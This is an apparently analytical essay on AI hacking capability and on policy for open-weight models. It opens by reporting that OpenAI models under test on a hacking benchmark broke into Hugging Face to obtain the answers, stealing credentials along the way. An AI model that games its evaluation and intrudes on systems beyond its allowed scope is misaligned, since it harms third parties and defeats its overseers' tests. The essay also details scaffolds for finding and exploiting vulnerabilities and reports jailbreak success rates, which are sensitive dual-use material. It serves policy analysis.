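The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to a later Hugging Face reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI had been testing its models on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them. They entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

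Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, which it uses to pick out serious warnings from the many harmless ones its security systems produce each day. The log of the attack contained more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. To work out what the attacker had done, the company had AI agents read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials the attacker had touched.

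Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The company did not name the models at first, and *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) described them only as American. Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026).

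Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it contained, never left the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. The investigation found that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials but had not tampered with the public models or datasets. The company closed the route the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

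Hugging Face has a commercial interest in how open models are seen, because its business depends on people sharing them. But OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when the two security teams made contact. The estimate of the time saved is Hugging Face's own. Without GLM-5.2, the company could still have investigated by hand or with the outside specialists it also hired. The model mainly added speed, which matters a good deal when stolen credentials may still work.

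Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaints to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. SANS, which trains security professionals, gives the same advice and warns against treating an exception process as a fallback. A vetted-access programme might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to send the attacker's data to another company.

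Hugging Face had the machines and staff to switch models during an emergency, but most companies do not. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a business with less equipment could manage with the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on fairly affordable hardware. Neither cited a test.

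## Whether dangerous capability lies in the model or in the system around it

Restricting access to a model controls who can use it, but finding and exploiting software flaws also takes expertise and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. Somebody has to decide where to look and which of the model's reports to believe. Some researchers argue that a good scaffold and enough expertise can make up for a weaker model. If they are right, restricting Mythos Preview withheld only one part of what attackers need, and they could use a downloaded model instead. The evidence supports their argument much better for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

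### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

A report that a model "found" a vulnerability can refer to any of three tasks. In the easiest, a person gives the model one function, a named piece of a program that may be only a few dozen lines long, and asks what is wrong with it. The model has to understand the code but doesn't have to decide where to look.

Finding the same flaw in a whole codebase is mostly a search problem. The core of an operating system has millions of lines, nearly all of them harmless. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) divides the work into four steps. An AI agent maps the program, narrows down which parts to examine, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, and tests it, for example by running an input that should trigger the flaw.

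Exploiting a flaw takes further work, because many flaws only crash a program at first. To take control of the machine, the attacker usually has to get past several protections in turn. Defenders can often repair a flaw without knowing exactly how someone would exploit it.

### AISLE's test of the Mythos showcase flaws

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's founder Fort published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which reports a test using two flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model's abilities. Fort isolated the relevant code and gave it to smaller models, most of them open-weight.

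The first flaw had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system, for 17 years. Code for sharing files over a network copied part of an incoming message into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models the function containing the flaw and told them that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length of the data came from the incoming message. Each model answered in a single reply, without using tools or running code.

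All eight models found the flaw and rated it as serious. They were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Codestral 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The second flaw was 27 years old and much subtler. It was in the networking code of OpenBSD, another free operating system. It depended on very large numbers wrapping round to the other end of their range, as a car's mileage counter does when it runs out of digits. Fort suggested in the prompt that the models consider this wraparound. Gpt-oss-120b produced a full explanation of the flaw and essentially the same repair that OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2 explained much of the flaw, and the other six models did worse. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, classified the OpenBSD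 code as robust.

Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small open models classified it correctly, while many larger closed ones wrongly reported a vulnerability. He concluded that no model is best at every security task and that ability doesn't rise smoothly with size or price. However, some of the Java results were from May 2025, and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 passed.

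### What the test left out

The main objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing the code. The Hacker News commenter johnfn compared this to pointing at one acre of land and asking whether there was any gold in it. johnfn also quoted Anthropic's account of its OpenBSD search, which took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search to much the same code, and that Anthropic's scaffold did this by ranking files by how likely they were to contain flaws.

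False alarms were a more damaging problem. After a reader questioned the results, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time, so their success on the original code was little evidence that they could tell flawed code from sound code.

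False alarms matter a great deal in a large search. Suppose that ten of 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, and that a model flags all ten along with two-thirds of the others. It would produce about 6,660 false alarms, and only one report in 667 would be real. The models would probably do better on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which look very much like the flawed originals, but even a far lower error rate would leave a lot of reports to check.

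The test also didn't include building an exploit. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they explained why the system's usual protections wouldn't stop an attack. But his question had already given them the relevant facts about those protections. He then told them that the attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this problem by spreading the attack over 15 messages. None of the smaller models proposed that. Some suggested other solutions, which Fort didn't test.

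Semgrep, a security company that sells code scanners, measured how much the choice of code matters in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) the entire file containing each of the two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per model on each flaw. In the 80 attempts, a model named the right function as its main finding only three times and never gave a complete explanation.

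The models did much better when the researchers gave them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", therefore somewhat understates the models' performance, unless picking out the function counts as such a hint. In a real search, knowing which function to examine would be a very large hint.

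Semgrep used a simple prompt and no specialised scaffold, so its whole-file results don't refute Fort's claim about what a scaffold can add. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, another company, Vidoc Security, ran Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, and the model reproduced the flaw in all three runs. The companies' methods differed in other ways, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* also reports that neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 fully reproduced two other Mythos findings, in the widely used libraries FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

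### Scanning a whole operating system

Johnfn had also proposed a fairer test, in which a small model would sweep all of FreeBSD. Johnfn predicted that the model would report the flaw along with so much nonsense that the result would be useless. Fort's *System Over Model*, published on 14 April, reported a sweep of this kind.

He wrote a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then uses the briefing to look for flaws. In further rounds, the scanner challenges each finding and searches the rest of the code for evidence against it. It doesn't run any code or plan its own investigation.

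Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw and on the repaired version, three times each. Gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and gpt-oss-20b found it in two. Neither model reported it in the repaired file, although gpt-oss-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function in every run of the earlier test. The extra checking seems to have eliminated those false alarms but caused one missed detection. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two out of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test.

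These comparisons favour the scaffold, but Fort knew what he was looking for and had written the prompts for this general type of flaw. Three runs is also very few. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, and both models at first seemed to miss the flaw.

The full sweep covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines in ten hours. Fort ran it with GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap closed model that anyone could buy access to. All of his experiments for the article cost less than $100 in model use. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks, and his team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, both by hand and with AI coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported, including a memory error about 26 years old. In September, AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at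 Cybersecurity* stated that FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed and patched the new flaws.

Johnfn's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, since an expert team could manage the noise. But the team still had to check the results, and Fort doesn't say what share of the 30 to 40 findings were real. The scanner also isn't reported to have found the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and Fort expects that it would miss many of the vulnerabilities AISLE had found in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. A simple scaffold with a cheap model can find some old, serious flaws at very low cost, but it would miss many that a better system can find.

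### AISLE's later record

AISLE's commercial system has a much stronger record than the simple scanner. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the system had found more than 200 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities by June. They included 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* notes that FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April, of which three credited an Anthropic researcher using Claude and three credited AISLE.

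These flaws are better evidence than any test AISLE could run on itself, because the software's maintainers confirmed them. They show that defenders can find important flaws in heavily audited software without Mythos Preview. But a count of public credits can't establish that AISLE's system is better at finding them, because it leaves out how severe each flaw was, how long each company searched and what Anthropic had found but not yet published. Expertise also contributed, since a security researcher using AISLE's system found its three FreeBSD flaws.

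The record also cannot show what open-weight models would have achieved alone, because AISLE uses many models, including some of Anthropic's. Better evidence comes from AgentFlow, a research system that searches automatically for a good scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a major web browser. The browser's developer confirmed all ten, and two were critical. However, the search used 192 processors for a week, which is more than most lone attackers could manage.

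Even a plain open-weight model may be good enough to find some kinds of flaw. In August Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. The test covered one common type of web flaw, in which users can reach other people's records because a site doesn't check their permission. An open-weight model did better than Mythos and cost $4.29 a run. The ranking is rough, because Semgrep graded Mythos differently from the others and ran it in a product designed to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

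Proving that a suspected flaw is real also seems to depend heavily on tools. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) examined commercial programs whose source code is not available. General-purpose agents spotted flaws almost as well as specialised ones but struggled to prove they were real. With specialised tools for exploring and debugging the programs, they became competitive at that too. Access to the best model matters less at these stages than Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview might suggest.

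### Where the model still matters

Fort doesn't claim, however, that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. When Anthropic compared its own models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

In *ExploitBench*, independent researchers Lee and Brumley (2026) found a similar gap and tested whether a scaffold could close it. They ran nine models with the same basic tools on the benchmark's 41 Chrome flaws. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the flaws, and the other eight models, three of them open-weight, achieved it on none. GPT-5.5 achieved it once when run in OpenAI's own coding software. Prompting the models partway through to keep going helped some of them reach stages before code execution, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro considerably worse.

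These scaffolds were general-purpose, and one designed for exploits can do more. In November, *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported results for such a scaffold running two open-weight models. The table compares it with ordinary coding agents running the same models.

| Benchmark | Open-weight model | Ordinary agent | Specialised scaffold | Best closed result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
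| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | GLM-5.2 | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 100% on 35 tasks (Mythos Preview) |
| CVE-Bench (web flaws, no description given) | GLM-5.2 | 26 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 93.1% on 34 tasks (GPT-5.6) |
| ExploitGym (difficult exploits) | GLM-5.2 | 39 solved | 79 solved | 293 solved (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ExploitGym (difficult exploits) | GLM-5.3 | 130 solved | 157 solved | 293 solved (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

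On the two easier benchmarks, the scaffold brought GLM-5.2 roughly level with the best closed models. On ExploitGym, it doubled the number of tasks GLM-5.2 solved, but GLM-5.3, released two months later, solved even more with an ordinary agent. Even with the scaffold, GLM-5.3 solved far fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, which solved 247.

The ExploitGym comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Wang and colleagues ran their scaffold on only 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 485 with GLM-5.3, chosen by their own security experts, while the other results cover all 869. The scaffold might have solved some of the tasks it never attempted, but it had eight hours per task instead of six. Testing it on more tasks could narrow the gap, but closing it would take well over 100 more successes with GLM-5.3.

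Part of the scaffold's benefit came from expertise that the researchers had built into it. In a smaller trial, the scaffold running GLM-5.3 solved 30 of 40 tasks with this expert knowledge and 24 without it. Once somebody has written such knowledge into a scaffold, other people can use it by copying the scaffold, which is much easier than learning it themselves.

For the hardest exploits, then, a better scaffold helps but doesn't replace a better model. Restricting access to Mythos Preview probably limited exploit writing more than it limited the discovery of flaws. It gave less protection against simpler attacks, which an open-weight model with a good scaffold can already carry out.

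### "Systems, not models"

Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting a model is "necessary but not sufficient" and that governments should also assess the systems people build with it. They explicitly don't claim that systems matter more than models, but their experiments suggest that evaluators can overstate the harm from jailbreaks and credit a model with abilities that come from its scaffold.

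Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds and controls a scaffold should have a duty to assess the resulting system. The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on those who develop a model or put an AI system into service. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Building a scaffold takes no training, so someone who uses one to turn a weak model into a capable hacking system may have no clear duty to assess it. Riegler and colleagues intend their proposal for evaluators and companies, and accept that attackers would ignore it.

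They also consider the objection that effective scaffolds take expertise, so restricting the best models still holds back the typical attacker. They reply that offensive-AI policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who already have that expertise. This reply seems to help the case for restrictions as much as it hurts it. A group with good scaffolds and skilled staff may lack only a stronger model, and the ExploitGym results suggest that such a group would gain a lot from one.

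Riegler and colleagues also recognise that their view of capability gives developers a reason to restrict models. If a developer can't predict what a model will be able to do in other people's scaffolds, keeping control of the weights is a sensible precaution. GLM-5.2's improvement on ExploitGym came five months after Z.AI gave up that control.

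## Proposals to restrict open-weight models themselves

No government can take back GLM-5.2 now that people have downloaded it, so proposals to restrict open weights mostly concern future models. Governments could test a model before its developer publishes the weights, or limit who may download them. They could also ban certain developers' models, hold hosts and distributors responsible for misuse, or require companies to disclose which models they use. By late November 2026, the US government had adopted very little of this, and American rules could not stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights.

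### Review before release

A release review happens while the developer still has the only copy, so a bad result can keep a dangerous model private. Developers can already submit new models for US government review under the executive order of June 2026, but the review reportedly doesn't cover open weights. White House officials told leading American developers on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would not go through it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt too, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's rules.

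The exemption can make it easier to publish a model than to host it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a configuration error by the testing company let the model reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would put that version outside the review even though Meta could never withdraw it.

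MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the same review for open and closed models. Critics object that reviewing an open model is pointless because attackers will use a copy without guardrails. He replies that people can also remove safety features from closed models by fine-tuning them. This isn't very convincing, since the host of a closed model can stop the fine-tuning. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the refusals and train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the altered version.

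Reviewers would also have to allow for improvements after release. Further post-training or a better scaffold can make published weights much more capable, as happened with Z.AI's GLM models. Users may soon push a model that only just passes review over the threshold.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that American regulators could borrow from aircraft certification, the staged approval of medicines and the rules for nuclear plants. But a regulator that misjudges the risk can ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine, while published weights cannot be recalled. A licence to publish weights would therefore need a stricter test than a licence to host the same model.

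MacCarthy would make compliance with an American review a condition of access to the US market, because foreign developers could otherwise ignore it. That might persuade a company that sells hosted access to Americans, but a developer that releases its weights for free and earns its money in China would have less reason to comply.

The think tank CNAS (2026) makes a more modest proposal that doesn't depend on Chinese cooperation. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. The assessment would come too late to stop anyone from downloading the weights, but defenders would learn from it what to prepare for. Testers can finish even earlier when a developer offers hosted access before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

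### Staged release and verified downloads

Governments could also require developers to release weights in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes choosing among several degrees of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. It finds no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish an advanced model. Z.AI voluntarily released GLM-5.3 in stages.

One possible stage would let only verified users download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to restricted medical databases, though they think it would need to be newly and carefully designed. A hospital or university could apply for a model, run it on its own machines and agree not to pass it on. This arrangement would keep most of the benefits of open weights, including privacy and the freedom to fine-tune.

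The rule would bind the developer and each approved user, but every user would have a complete copy of the weights. If each user had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 percent with 100 users and 63 percent with 1,000. Meta tried a version of this in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly.

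If the weights leaked, limiting them to verified users would mainly affect people who obey the restriction. A verified-user stage is therefore more useful for giving defenders a few months' head start than as a permanent arrangement. It also works only if no other developer has published an equally capable model without checks.

### Bans and sanctions on Chinese models

Most American proposals for bans concern Chinese models, and they address two dangers. A Chinese model could harm the company that uses it, for instance through a hidden flaw or because the company comes to depend on it. Someone could also use the model to attack others. A ban on government use can reduce the first danger but does almost nothing to prevent such attacks.

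An order made public in October already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would have stopped agencies from using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries unless they had special approval, MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* reported.

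On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation and called for broader limits. They want to prohibit all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that none of the 12 recommendations has become law, and that the investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at the three companies it examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

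The two committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They acknowledge that a model is harder to trace because people can adapt and rename it. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in late September and early October. A ban on American agencies' use of DeepSeek would not have prevented those breaches.

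Sanctions would apply to the developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any of these companies on the Entity List over distillation. Suppliers need a licence to export controlled items to companies on that list. Z.AI, which the committees call by its earlier name, Zhipu, is already on it. The listing may make it harder for Z.AI to get chips, but it didn't stop the company from publishing GLM-5.2 or Americans from downloading it. Financial sanctions could stop American companies from buying hosted access or support, though a free download involves no payment.

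Banning the models themselves would be the strictest option. In July the White House reportedly preferred to ban specific models rather than all Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It had not banned any by November, according to The Straits Times.

MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, an AI reporter, who objects that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because attackers abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. He also thinks attackers would need either a site like Hugging Face or a large American cloud company, both of which are subject to US law.

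He is probably right that a ban would discourage casual users. But people could still copy weights from one another or download them from foreign sites. Downloading the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours on a 100-megabit connection. The comparison with guns also has a weakness, because one surviving copy of a model, unlike an illegal gun, can supply everyone who wants it.

Companies may stop using Chinese models without a ban. Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Phasing them out would reduce American dependence on Moonshot, but people who want to misuse the models would still have access to the weights.

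### Liability for hosts and distributors

Many companies that host or distribute open-weight models are American, so they are subject to US law even when the developer is Chinese. Officials have considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American hosts of Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Such an order could make these models less convenient and more expensive to use, and hosts might monitor their customers more closely.

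If the liability is too broad, American hosts may drop the models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that this would "drive startups to sketchier providers". Attackers could also move to a host abroad or a private machine, and American investigators would lose any chance of seeing their activity.

Narrower liability might avoid this. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should bind whoever controls the relevant decision, and uses drink-driving as an example. Drivers must stay below an alcohol limit, while in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer causes. By analogy, a host could be liable if it ignored clear signs that a customer was attacking someone, but not for every harmful answer its models produce.

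A site that only distributes weights, such as Hugging Face, can see that someone downloaded a model, but not what happened afterwards. It could reasonably be required to take down a model that failed an official review, including renamed copies it knows about. Requiring it to remove every model version that doesn't refuse requests would be harder to justify, since researchers and police also use these versions. Either requirement would slow down people who don't already have a copy, but wouldn't apply to sites in other countries.

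### Compulsory disclosure

In November Reuters reported a milder plan, under which American companies that use Chinese AI models would have to say so on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions. Reuters' sources did not make clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

A label saying only that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen might mislead customers into assuming that Alibaba receives their messages. In its response, Airbnb said it used only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate, according to a later version of Reuters' report in the Hindustan Times.

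The committees recommend a more detailed record, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components in a product, with standards for identifying where a model came from. This would be more useful for security because if researchers found a hidden flaw in Kimi K2.5, for example, companies could check whether their coding tools were built on it. The government could use such a list too, since Reuters found in September that a federal website was running an Alibaba model.

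The record would also help measure how widely companies use open weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports the committees' warning that billing data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them privately. But a disclosure rule would cover only companies that obey it, and nobody planning an attack would file a report.

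### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

Most countries' rules don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as a notable exception. Under Article 53 of the Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

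To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. Models released under some newer Chinese licences may not qualify, because those licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The exemption from these duties does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export list. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

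These duties also apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and the European Commission can fine them or order them to withdraw it. Such an order could remove a model from European companies' products and from sites that comply, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Reporting incidents is also difficult for a developer that can't see how people use its model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice cover open-weight releases. The Act is probably most useful before a model is released, when the developer can still respond to its own risk assessment.

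### Signs that China may limit releases

China has more direct power over the leading open-weight developers than the United States or the EU. In July 2026 Chinese officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

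President Xi Jinping still publicly supported open source on 17 July, when he told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage it, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. But in October, China proposed adding large AI models to its export-control list. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* describes this proposal as a potential shift in policy.

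If China's final rules treat posting weights online as an export, they could keep the next Kimi or GLM model off foreign machines far more effectively than an American ban. A rule that allowed publication inside China would be less effective, because one person could copy the weights abroad. China also seems to be aiming to protect its own technology and security, and foreign defenders would lose access as well as attackers.

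### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. These protections would apply only if weights count as speech, and no court decision has settled that.

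The closest precedent is from the early 1990s, when the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. That meant Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, the government loosened the rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

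Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from Bernstein's program because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression. If so, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it.

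Rozenshtein's distinction seems stronger for the weights file itself, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers study weights and share them to support their findings, so publishing them can also have an expressive purpose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle isn't a message from any person, without denying that weights can raise First Amendment issues.

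If publishing weights is partly expressive, a court might apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case of a man who burned his draft card in protest. As FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains, a restriction can stand if it meets four conditions:

1. It is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
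3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. It restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

The government's reasons matter under the third condition. A rule against publishing models that can write working exploits concerns what the models do. But critics of Chinese models also object to their political content, and an article in Just Security cites CAISI's finding of "deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party". A ban based on that finding would look much more like censorship. Moonshot probably couldn't invoke the First Amendment from China, but Americans who wanted its weights might, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive foreign publications.

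*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that because the question is open, any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. The usual template is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film, and to prove its case there. Later decisions also require clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse licences as they please.

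For weights, this would mean publishing capability thresholds in advance, setting a deadline for testing and giving the developer a quick hearing before a judge. Judges might need to see classified evidence about what a model can do. The June letter to Anthropic had no published capability standard and no end date, so a similar letter forbidding someone to publish weights would be hard to defend if a court treated weights as speech.

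### What a rule could still delay

A rule restricting open-weight releases can delay attackers only until a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equally capable model. Raschka's December estimates put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If an American rule had kept Ergo private, attackers could still have used the better Chinese model. If Ergo was the best open model from outside China, a Chinese rule covering K3.1 Pro and its domestic rivals might have delayed attackers by up to 84 days.

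That delay would matter most for long attacks. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, a model 84 days behind one that can complete a ten-hour task could complete a task of about seven hours. Defenders could use the time to fix flaws, though a determined attacker might close some of the gap with a better scaffold.

A joint American and Chinese rule could last longer, until a developer in a third country caught up or somebody stole the weights. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate on narrow, technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that exempting open models from the American review removes an incentive for China to take part. Both countries would have to accept limits on their own developers, and so far they have not agreed on a common threshold for publishing weights.

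Any restrictions would need to come quickly. According to the committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.AI's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.AI, and GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models on ExploitGym. But if the comparison is even roughly right, a review that takes a year to set up would come too late for the capability that prompted it and could apply only to later ones.

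## Whether policy should restrict capability or strengthen the ecosystem

A delay of a few months protects people only if defenders use it. Supporters of restrictions want to keep the strongest models away from attackers for as long as possible. Opponents would put most of the effort into repairing software, detecting attacks and getting good models to defenders. These aims conflict whenever a restriction also keeps defenders from using the models.

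The argument became very public in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 prompted a group of technology companies to publish a letter on 24 July defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later.

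### The case for restricting capability

The argument for restriction has three premises:

1. The strongest models can do dangerous things that earlier models couldn't.
2. Nobody can take back a model's weights after its developer publishes them.
3. Delay prevents harm, because defenders can act before attackers have the same capability.

The evidence that the strongest models are different comes mostly from hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. They credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar, but report that this head start lasted about five months, until Z.AI released GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past that model's safeguards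 between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

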